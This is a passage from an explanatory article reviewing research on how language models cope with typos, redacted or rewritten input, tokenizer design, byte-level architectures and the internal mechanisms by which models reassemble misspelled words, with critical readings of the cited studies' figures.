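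Other models' scores also suggest that some of the rewritten problems no longer had a recoverable answer. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the beginner-level Arabic rewrites of GSM8K. All seven scored between 65% and 71%, and the much newer GPT-5.2 reached only 71.7%. If the rewritten problems were merely hard to read, the strongest models should have scored clearly higher than the rest. The similar scores suggest that a quarter or more of the problems had become unanswerable. However, the seven models also had similar scores on the original problems, between 91% and 96%, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

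On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two options fits a sentence, all seven models averaged below 50% on the beginner-level rewrites, worse than guessing. The models could also answer "none of the above", and presumably did so when neither option fitted the rewritten sentence, which is sensible but counts as an error.

The Harvard scoring has a similar weakness. The researchers limited answers on the maths and multiple-choice tests to 100 tokens and marked any answer they could not parse as wrong. A model that used up its tokens interpreting a garbled problem could fail even if its reasoning was sound.

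Models can still lose accuracy when the question survives. Romanou and colleagues checked whether their alterations changed the correct answer or removed information needed to find it, and 99.8% of the cases they judged had kept everything crucial. A language model made most of these judgements, and three human experts labelled a sample of the riskiest cases. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change on each test lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. A typical change would do less harm.

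Learner English also seems to affect replies when more of the meaning survives. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate real users' Chinese writing requests into English at different levels of fluency. People rated how well 100 of the translations kept the original meaning, giving an average of 4.13 out of 5. The researchers then gave 5,000 of the English requests to 34 open models. Misspellings and grammatical errors rarely carried over into the replies, but requests with weaker vocabulary or organisation received weaker replies. Raising one such quality by a point on a four-point scale improved the reply by only 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Some of this effect may come from lost information, because one of the qualities the researchers varied was how fully the request developed its ideas.

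### Altered health questions

The difference between misspelling information and removing it is clearer in health questions. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, which is specialised for medical text. The GPT and Llama models identified the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about patients' medical notes. BlueBERT did only the first two tasks.

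The study altered the text by adding typos, replacing words with others that sound similar, such as "decease" for "disease", or deleting words, which Joshi calls redaction. It introduced typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of characters, deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of words, or replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of words with sound-alikes.

In 151 of 270 results, or 56%, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. This sounds like a large body of evidence, but the 270 results appear to count several measures of the same answers separately. There were eight pairings of model and task and nine alterations, which makes 72 distinct conditions. Joshi also gives results for these 72:

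| Alteration | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alikes | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redactions | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Redactions never helped, caused all four of the collapses, and violate task preservation more clearly than any other alteration. One question asked how a drug had affected a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the whites of the eyes, and overall quality of life. After redaction it asked about the patient's "scleral and overall quality of". No reader could tell that the question was about yellowing. The program deleted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but set its rate as a share of all words. In a ten-word sentence with five such words, a rate of 50% would remove all five. The drop in performance therefore measures how much of the answer depended on the missing words,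 and a doctor given the same text would struggle too.

Damage to the text can even raise a score. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease". The model classified the undamaged text as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which counted as wrong. When errors obscured words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the expected label. Joshi suggests that the errors removed a distraction. But gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the model's first answer was defensible, and its score rose only because the errors hid the diagnosis.

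For patients, a change in advice matters more than a change in classification. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts intact, including typos, extra spaces, capital letters, anxious or colourful language, and swapped gender. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied to them, and a language model recorded whether each reply advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

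Models can give different advice each time they receive the same message, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed without any edits. After this correction, typos changed the advice about managing at home in 7.0% of cases, about seeing a clinician in 3.1% and about tests in 0.9%. Colourful language had a larger effect on all three, at 12.9%, 5.4% and 6.9% respectively.

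MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7% to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home for all nine changes. The published table does not support this, because the figure of about 7% counts changes in both directions. The shift from seeking care to managing at home averaged 4.6 points across the nine changes. For typos it was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Gourabathina and colleagues did find that typos raised the rate of wrong advice to stay at home by 1.8 points, measured against clinicians' answers.

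The same researchers gave the models 1,333 diagnostic cases, mostly from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model read a written case or took part in a simulated conversation. Putting the text in lower case and swapping the patient's gender each lowered accuracy about as much. Such similar effects from such different changes are surprising. Some shared feature of the altered cases or their scoring may be partly responsible, but the researchers did not investigate this.

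*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, used doctors to check whether the question stayed the same after a patient's message was edited. The researchers changed the message's tone or the patient's gender, without adding typos, and collected recommendations from ten doctors and five models. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did.

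The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. On these cases, accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.3 for MedGemma 27B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 32B. Individual doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the selection favours them because it removes the cases in which their majority recommendation changed.

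Every model still shows a real loss in this kind of analysis, which the Harvard data lack. The analysis does not prove that the two versions were medically equivalent, since a doctor might give the same yes-or-no recommendation for a somewhat different case. The errors also went in a different direction from those in the earlier study. Most of these models tended to recommend more care than the doctors thought necessary, and the altered messages often strengthened that tendency.

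## Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

A tokenizer usually turns a misspelled word into unfamiliar tokens, so a different tokenizer might make a model more robust. Comparing released models such as Llama and Qwen can't settle this, because they also differ in architecture, training text and length of training, and any of these could explain why one handles typos better. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer, and released them with a test as TokSuite.

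Each model has about 1 billion parameters, not counting its table of token vectors, and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The tokenizers come from existing sources such as GPT-2, GPT-4o and Qwen 3. ByT5's tokenizer has the smallest vocabulary, with 259 entries, because it treats each byte as a token. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Farsi letter takes two. The largest vocabularies have about 256,000 entries.

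The models also share their starting values, because training begins from random numbers and a lucky draw could favour one tokenizer. The researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and drew one random vector for each entry, so two models whose tokenizers both contain "dog" start with the same vector for it.

The test is built around 40 easy sentences to complete, each with a few possible answers, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated them from English into the other four languages and altered them in ways typical of each language. For example, someone typing Turkish on an English keyboard writes "s" for "ş", and a Chinese speaker may write in Latin letters. The full test has 4,941 items, counting all the altered versions and 64 questions on maths and science.

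### What the tokenizer changed

The next table shows seven of the fourteen models. Each row is labeled with the model's tokenizer, so the GPT-4o row describes a small model that uses GPT-4o's tokenizer. The last column is the clean score multiplied by the share of it that the model kept. It is approximate because the two published averages weight the questions differently.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Clean score | Average relative drop | Score on altered text |
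|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 63% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 80% | 22% | 62% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85% | 24% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 88% | 26% | 65% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% | 62% |

TokenMonster had the smallest drop, although its vocabulary is small and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps. TokenMonster unifies variants such as "hello" and "Hello", or "hello" with and without a space in front, whereas Gemma 2's tokenizer has separate tokens for them. The experiment cannot confirm that consistency helps, because the fourteen tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size, source text and splitting rules.

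The last column makes TokenMonster's result less impressive. Its model answered about as many altered questions correctly as the others did, and its drop was small partly because it had the lowest clean score. The same effect was stronger in a further experiment, where the researchers applied a method that makes Gemma 2 predict bytes instead of tokens. Its drop shrank from 26% to 17%, but its clean score fell from 86% to 65%, so it gave fewer correct answers on altered text than before.

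XGLM ranks where it does because of one kind of alteration, styled characters such as circled or superscript letters. These characters lowered the other models' scores by 51% to 61% but XGLM's by only 11%, because its tokenizer first converts them to plain letters. Without that category, XGLM's average drop would be about 23%, the same as for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3.

Chance also explains some of the differences. The researchers trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random values, and the average drops were 24%, 26% and 27%. Nine of the fourteen tokenizers fall within that range, four more are just below it at 22%, and only TokenMonster is clearly outside it.

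All the drops may be inflated because the researchers kept only questions that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and that luck would not carry over to an altered version of the question.

The models were also trained on different amounts of text. ByT5's tokens are so short that 100 billion of them covered only 100 gigabytes, compared with 216 for TokenMonster and 477 for XGLM. ByT5 and TokenMonster, which had the lowest clean scores, were therefore trained on the least text. To check whether this affected robustness, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text. The average drops were between 23% and 25%, which they take as confirmation that the amount of text does not explain robustness. But Comma lost the advantage it had in the main experiment, as its average drop rose from 22% to 24% while those of the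 other three fell from 26%. The retraining also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two models for which the question matters most.

### A misplaced space in Turkish

Typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and similar noise lowered scores by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı", which means "number of days". Moving the space by one letter turns it into "güns ayısı".

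The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, has one token for "gün" (day) and one for "sayısı" (number of). It splits the misspelled phrase into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", and "ay" is also the Turkish word for "month". Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which splits the word for "day" as well. ByT5 receives the same thirteen bytes as before, with two swapped. On Turkish typos in general, ByT5's score fell by 11%, about half as much as mBERT's (23%) and Llama 3.2's (22%).

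Tokenizers break up some languages more than others, even when the text has no errors. Byte-pair encoding learns few merges for a language that is rare in the text used to build the vocabulary. Many tokenizers also start from bytes, and letters outside the Latin alphabet often take two or three bytes, so some merges only assemble single letters. GPT-2's tokenizer, built from English text, uses 1.3 tokens per English word and 4.9 per Farsi word. XGLM's tokenizer, built for many languages, uses 1.2 per English word and 1.4 per Farsi word.

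However, the researchers found no significant correlation between fertility and robustness across the whole test. For example, the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Comma both use just over three tokens per Turkish word, but Turkish typos lowered the GPT-2 model's score by 22% and the Comma model's by 4%.

The gap between English and the other languages also has simpler causes. The models trained on less than half as much text in each of the other languages as in English. The tests also differ between languages. For example, the Chinese test of missing spaces uses Latin letters, which alone lower scores by 60%. For the same kind of error, the gap varies by language. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 18% in English and Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi.

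### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version in two other sizes. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the number of parameters, because the average drop hardly changed. The separate categories tell a different story about typos:

| Parameters | All alterations | Noise in English | Noise in other languages | Styled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
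| 300 million | 26% | 20% | 26% | 57% |
| 1 billion | 26% | 15% | 24% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 9% | 14% | 60% |

The drop from noise in English more than halved between the smallest and the largest model. This reduction is at least as large as the difference between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers, which lost 10% and 19% on the same items. The overall average obscures the improvement because larger models handled styled characters no better and several other categories only slightly better.

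This agrees with the MulTypo results, where larger versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 had smaller relative drops. Altıntaş and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Chai, Fang and colleagues that adding parameters reduces sensitivity to typos but doesn't eliminate it.

Longer training also seems to help. The released Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, lost only 2% from noise in English, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer lost 16%. The tokenizer cannot explain that gap, though the two models also differ in ways other than training length. In the other languages, the released model did only slightly better, losing 20% compared with 25%.

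### Wrong letters and missing words

TokSuite mostly compares one altered version of a question with the original. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) instead measures how performance declines as noise increases. It tests 13 noise rates from 0% to 50%, replacing that share of the characters with random ones or removing that share of the words.

They first tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector so that a program can compare sentences by meaning. The score was how well the model's similarity judgments matched people's. For a noise rate ε, the researchers fitted this curve:

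score with noise / clean score = A × e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

A is the share of the score that noise can destroy, and k is how quickly it does so. For these nine models A was almost exactly 1, so the share of the clean score that remains is e^(−kε), where ε is the share of words or characters affected. When words were missing, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. With k = 1.5, removing 30% of the words should leave e^(−0.45), or 64%, of the clean score, and the models kept 63% to 65%. With wrong characters, k ranged from 5.7 to 8.7. By the formula, the score halves when 46% of the words are missing or when 8% to 12% of the characters are wrong.

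Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. Removing a word deletes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but a wrong character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently. The new split depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the same typo changes the input in different ways for models with different tokenizers.

The researchers counted how many tokens had to change to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. At the same rate, character noise changed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as missing words did. A text has more characters than words, so the same rate means more edits for characters, but the researchers describe this gap as the effect of a single edit. The difference per edit was much smaller, with one wrong character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one missing word changing 1.0 to 1.7.

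If the damage comes from splitting words into different tokens, a model that reads single characters should lose less of its score. The researchers tested this with CANINE, a character-level model, and three models that use ordinary tokens. All four received the same further training in comparing sentences. With 10% of characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words missing, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE was not more robust to every kind of error. CANINE also differed from the others in architecture and earlier training, so this is a weaker control than TokSuite.

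In TokSuite, reading bytes helped much less. ByT5 lost 14% from noise in English, close to the average of 15%. The amount of noise may explain the difference, since replacing 10% of characters damages far more than 10% of words. Reading bytes did not help with dialect. ByT5 lost 29% on Farsi dialects (average 30%), 15% on Turkish (average 15%) and 15% on Italian (average 12%).

Tao and colleagues then measured how far noise shifted the next-token probabilities of 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The pattern was similar but milder. The models' curves varied by 2.0% around their average when words were missing and by 4.8% when characters were wrong. Probabilities shifted most in the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. This is consistent with the finding that larger models resist typos better, because a model can change its prediction for the next token and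 still answer correctly.

### Training on wrong letters

Tao and colleagues also continued training some of the models on noisy text. With 10% of characters wrong, the average shift in next-token probabilities fell from 0.30 to 0.17, where the maximum possible is 0.69. But training on text with missing words produced the same reduction. The improvement may therefore come partly from the additional training itself, and the published comparison doesn't include a model given the same training on clean text.

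Their fine-tuning experiment does include that control. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to sort news by topic and to judge whether a film review is positive, using either clean examples or a mixture that included examples with wrong characters. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy after clean training, then after noisy training.

| Model and task | Clean test | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
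|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, news | 67% / 68% | 67% / 69% | 46% / 59% |
| 1.5 billion, reviews | 90% / 87% | 79% / 77% | 57% / 62% |
| 7 billion, news | 76% / 72% | 76% / 73% | 61% / 66% |
| 7 billion, reviews | 91% / 91% | 83% / 88% | 55% / 74% |

Tao and colleagues emphasise the gains of 13 and 19 points in the last column and describe clean accuracy as preserved. At that column's 30% noise rate, however, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error, far more than in ordinary typing. In two of the four rows, noisy training lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points on clean text, and also lowered it at every noise rate tested below 30%. At rates that a careless typist might reach, noisy training shows a clear benefit only for the larger model on the review task.

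### Models that group bytes

ByT5 and CANINE avoid the sudden change in tokens by using no token longer than a letter, but this makes the input much longer. A Llama 3 token averages 4.4 bytes, so a model that reads one byte at a time needs more than four times as many steps for the same text. Newer designs read bytes but group them before the largest part of the model processes them.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, form the groups according to how predictable the text is. A small language model estimates the probability p of each possible next byte. The program then calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

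H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.08 bits. In the simplest version, a new group of bytes, called a patch, starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In a sentence that mentions "George R.R. Martin", both the "G" and the "e" after it are hard to predict, but the rest of the name is then easy, so "G" becomes one patch and "eorge R.R. Martin" another.

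A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector. A large network, which does most of the computing, processes one patch at a time, and a small decoder generates the next bytes. Raising the threshold makes the patches longer and reduces the compute needed to run the model.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared this model (BLT) with one that uses Llama 3's tokenizer. Both have 8 billion parameters and trained on the same collection of text with the same amount of computing. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1, which trained on about sixteen times as much text. The test was HellaSwag, the task of choosing a passage's continuation, with five kinds of noise:

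| Test text | Llama 3 tokenizer | Llama 3.1 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Characters repeated | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| Capitals with a space after each | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of the five kinds of noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

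BLT lost 20% of its clean score on average, and the comparable tokenizer model lost 28%. Llama 3.1 also lost 20%, so training on much more text was as effective as changing the design. BLT led the comparable model by 4.4 points on deleted characters, the kind of noise closest to ordinary typos.

BLT also did better in languages whose text tokenizers break into many pieces. Its BLEU score for translating Bengali into English was 12.7, compared with 4.7 for the tokenizer model. For Georgian the scores were 7.4 and 1.7, both too low for useful translation.

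Other byte models have been less robust. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested a released BLT model with 1 billion parameters, it lost 6% from noise in English but 23% in the other languages. The 1-billion-parameter version of Bolmo, which also groups bytes, lost 23% in English, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models. The researchers point out that these models still learn from their training text where to divide words. A typo makes the next bytes harder to predict, so it could shift patch boundaries much as it shifts token boundaries.

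*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing text only at spaces. A small encoder turns the letters of each word into one vector, the main network processes these vectors, and a small decoder spells out the next word. "Brwon" therefore remains one unit, with a vector based on its letters. A misplaced space, as in "güns ayısı", would still produce two wrong words.

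The researchers compared their hierarchical models with tokenizer models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of computing for both. The two kinds scored similarly on clean text, but the hierarchical models lost less accuracy when 10% of the characters in each word were shuffled, replaced or deleted. When the prompt was in capitals, the tokenizer models' accuracy fell by up to three times as much as the hierarchical models'. The researchers then continued training the 3-billion-parameter English models on German. The hierarchical model learned German better, forgot less English and trained 1.9 times as fast, because the other model's tokenizer broke German words into many pieces. Dividing text at spaces does not suit Chinese, which is written without them.

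### What reading bytes costs

Plain byte models still learn less than tokenizer models from the same amount of computing. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) investigated why by giving 1.7-billion-parameter byte models one advantage of tokens at a time. They measured how well the models predicted new text.

The amount of training text made a large difference. For the first 50,000 training steps, the researchers added together the vectors of each group of four bytes, so the model trained on four times as much text with the same amount of computing. After switching to single bytes, it soon overtook a model trained on single bytes throughout.

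Marking where tokens begin also helped. A model that received these marks during the first 50,000 steps predicted text better even after the researchers removed them. Marking where tokens end helped only while the marks were present, because an end mark reveals something about the next byte, often that it is a space. A larger table of input vectors brought little improvement, and training the model to predict whole tokens made it worse.

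Grouping bytes recovers much of the lost efficiency. With equal training computation, the 8-billion-parameter BLT averaged 61.1% on seven standard tests and the tokenizer model 60.0%. Versions with longer patches need more training before they show an advantage. When Pagnoni and colleagues compared models that take the same amount of computation to run, the tokenizer models were better after little training. BLT overtook them only after about two and a half to three times the amount of text considered optimal for a tokenizer model of that size. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and BLT's software may not yet run as efficiently as software for tokenizer models.

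A developer can avoid some of the training by converting an existing model. Pagnoni and colleagues placed Llama 3.1's parameters in BLT's main network and continued training. The converted model scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.3% for the original Llama 3.1. A BLT model trained from scratch with the same budget as the conversion scored 25.2%, about the guessing rate. Conversion lowered the score more on a test of writing short programs, from 47.2% to 38.2%.

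## How a model recovers a misspelled word internally

Most models still use ordinary tokenizers, so a typo can break a familiar token into fragments. Even then, the models answer many misspelled questions correctly. Several research groups have examined how models recover the intended word internally.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds to that vector in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. This network contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number called its activation.

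### Joining the pieces of a word

Even correctly spelled words often reach the model in pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They found that in the early layers, the last token of such a word loses information about the individual tokens. They interpret this loss as a trace of the model joining the tokens into a whole word, a process researchers call detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inner lexicon", in which feed-forward layers supply a vector for the whole word at its last token.

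To trace this process in Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that have their own token and compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", reached 0.91, but "error", split into "err" and "or", reached only 0.48.

The researchers then copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which moved the final vector towards "poor". Across 6,409 pairs with the same last piece, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful run. In pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" (both start with "fo"), copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the earlier piece,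 and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. All twelve models tested used these two steps, over one to ten layers.

Where a word is split affects how well a model recovers it. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continued much as it did after the intact word "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The experiment used only correctly spelled words, so it does not show what happens when a letter is wrong.

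### The search for typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the misspelling itself. They asked ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to name a word from its definition. For each model, they kept the 5,000 definitions (1,000 for Llama) that it answered correctly with the most confidence, so accuracy on clean text was 100% by design. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the token that mattered most for the answer.

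Turning "young" into "youneg" makes two changes at once, because it adds a wrong letter and replaces one token with two. The researchers therefore made a third set of inputs, in which the spelling is correct but the text has as many tokens as the misspelled version. Here "young" becomes "y" and "oung". Each neuron's score compares the three sets:

Δ_n = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split)

Each s is the neuron's average activation on one set, measured at the altered word and just before the answer. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.7 on split text and 0.8 on typos. Its score is 0.1, because it responds mostly to the extra tokens. Without the split text, it would have scored 0.6 and looked like a typo detector. The researchers labelled the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

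Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 all had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that the early and late neurons use nearby tokens to fix typos, and that the middle ones use the wider context. They based this on earlier research into what layers at each depth usually do, and did not test it by varying the context.

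They tested whether the neurons matter by setting the neurons' output to zero. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on clean text, then on text with one typo.

| Model | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% / 93% | 99% / 96% | 93% / 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |

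Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text, which suggests that they don't specialise in typos. The 2B model lost 16 points on clean text and 13 on misspelled text, the 9B model lost 7 and 3, and the 27B model lost 4 on both. This comparison is slightly biased against clean text, where a score of 100% can only fall, while some wrong answers on misspelled text may become right. Measuring from the random-neuron scores reduces this bias and gives losses of 14 points on both kinds of text for the 2B model, 6 on both for the 9B model, and 2 on clean text and 3 on misspelled text for the 27B model.

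The neurons are clearly important for reading in general, not just for recovering misspelled words. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word forms. Among the other seven models, only Qwen 2.5 3B, 14B and 32B lost more on misspelled text than on clean text, by 4 or 5 points.

A neuron can also score high whether it repairs a typo or is disrupted by one, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared 100 misspelled definitions that Gemma 2 still answered correctly with 100 that it got wrong. In the 9B and 27B models, the early layers had more typo neurons when the answer was wrong. In all three sizes, the layers between 20% and 40% of the way through the model had more typo neurons when the answer was right. Those layers are therefore a more likely place for repairs, though the researchers ran each experiment only once.

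The evidence on attention heads is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each head spreads its attention over the preceding tokens, and found that the heads most affected by typos spread it more widely. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the 1.5% of heads with the strongest response lowered accuracy on typos from 86% to 75%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 80%. In the 27B model, switching off random heads lowered accuracy much further, to 33%, compared with 67% for the typo heads. The random selection presumably included heads that the whole model depends on, so one random selection is a poor baseline. Accuracy on clean text fell about as much as accuracy on typos, or more. One of the "typo heads" in the 9B model tracked sentence boundaries.

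### Correct spelling in unusual tokens

The effect of fragments is easier to isolate when every letter is right. A tokenizer always cuts "cat" the same way, but its vocabulary also allows "c" and "at", or three separate letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models such non-canonical tokenizations of 20 tests. The models kept the following average shares of their usual scores:

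| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

At least for Qwen, broken tokens alone do little to prevent understanding. OLMo's figures overstate how much it understands, because they include correct guesses. On a set of hard science questions, most with four options, splitting the text into single characters lowered OLMo's accuracy from 77.0% to 32.4%. This is 42% of its original score, but not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing.

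Unusual tokens can even help. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models coped much worse when they had to write a reply. Given a request split into single characters, one wrote "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. To find out which part of it was responsible, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in several ways and measured what share of the words in its replies were common English words. The share was 79% with normal fine-tuning, 7% when the training examples ran the instruction and the response together without a marker between them, and 18% when the markers remained but separated two halves of an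 ordinary response. The model apparently needed examples of a request followed by a reply, with a marked boundary between them, though plain "Question" and "Answer" labels were enough to mark it.

When asked to repeat an oddly split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%, so the base model's problem was not mainly recognition. Neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model continues what looks like misspelled text in the same style, whereas fine-tuning teaches a model to reply fluently whatever the request looks like. This would fit the MulTypo results, in which instruction tuning did not make models more robust to typos.

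In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how models rebuild words from single characters. At each layer, they checked whether the original token was among the five vocabulary entries closest to any of that layer's vectors. Gemma 2 9B recovered most tokens in its early layers. Llama 3.2 3B recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. Tsuji and colleagues found a similar contrast between early and late typo neurons in the same two model families.

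Early recovery mattered more than late recovery for answering questions. Subtracting the recovered words starting in the early layers lowered accuracy sharply, but starting in the late layers had little effect. The late typo neurons in Llama may therefore contribute little to its answers, but Tsuji and colleagues did not test this by switching off early and late neurons separately. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery. However, recovery doesn't fully explain robustness. On easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama recovered 70% and lost 35.8.

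Results from English alone overstate how well models handle unusual token splits. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages. On randomly split text, Gemma 3 12B lost an average of 9.9% of its usual score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8%. Longer token sequences don't fully explain these losses. When the researchers used only splits with about the normal number of tokens, accuracy on science questions stayed at 88% in English but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian.

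Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces are more sensitive. But their measure stops working when this splitting is extreme. Qwen3 lost less than two points in Telugu, one of the languages they left out of the main comparison, because its tokenizer already cuts Telugu almost into single characters, leaving little to break up further.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3 on English science questions, with each question tokenized in 30 different ways. Its average accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. However, fine-tuning on 30 identical, normally tokenized copies raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. The relative drop from random splitting hardly changed, at 8.5% before and 8.6% after.

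### Scrambled words

People can often read words whose inner letters are out of order, an ability known as typoglycemia. Scrambling keeps all the letters, so it removes less information than replacing or deleting them. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) investigated how much it removes in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. "Form" and "from" become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is unknown, but only about 0.12% of the distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, have this problem. These words make up a larger share of running text because they include very common ones such as "from".

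Context usually shows which word is meant. The researchers hid each ambiguous word and had BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. This may overstate how much context helps, since always choosing the more common word would probably also score well, and the surrounding words were not scrambled. For "spectre" and "sceptre", BERT correctly identified "spectre" only 39% of the time.

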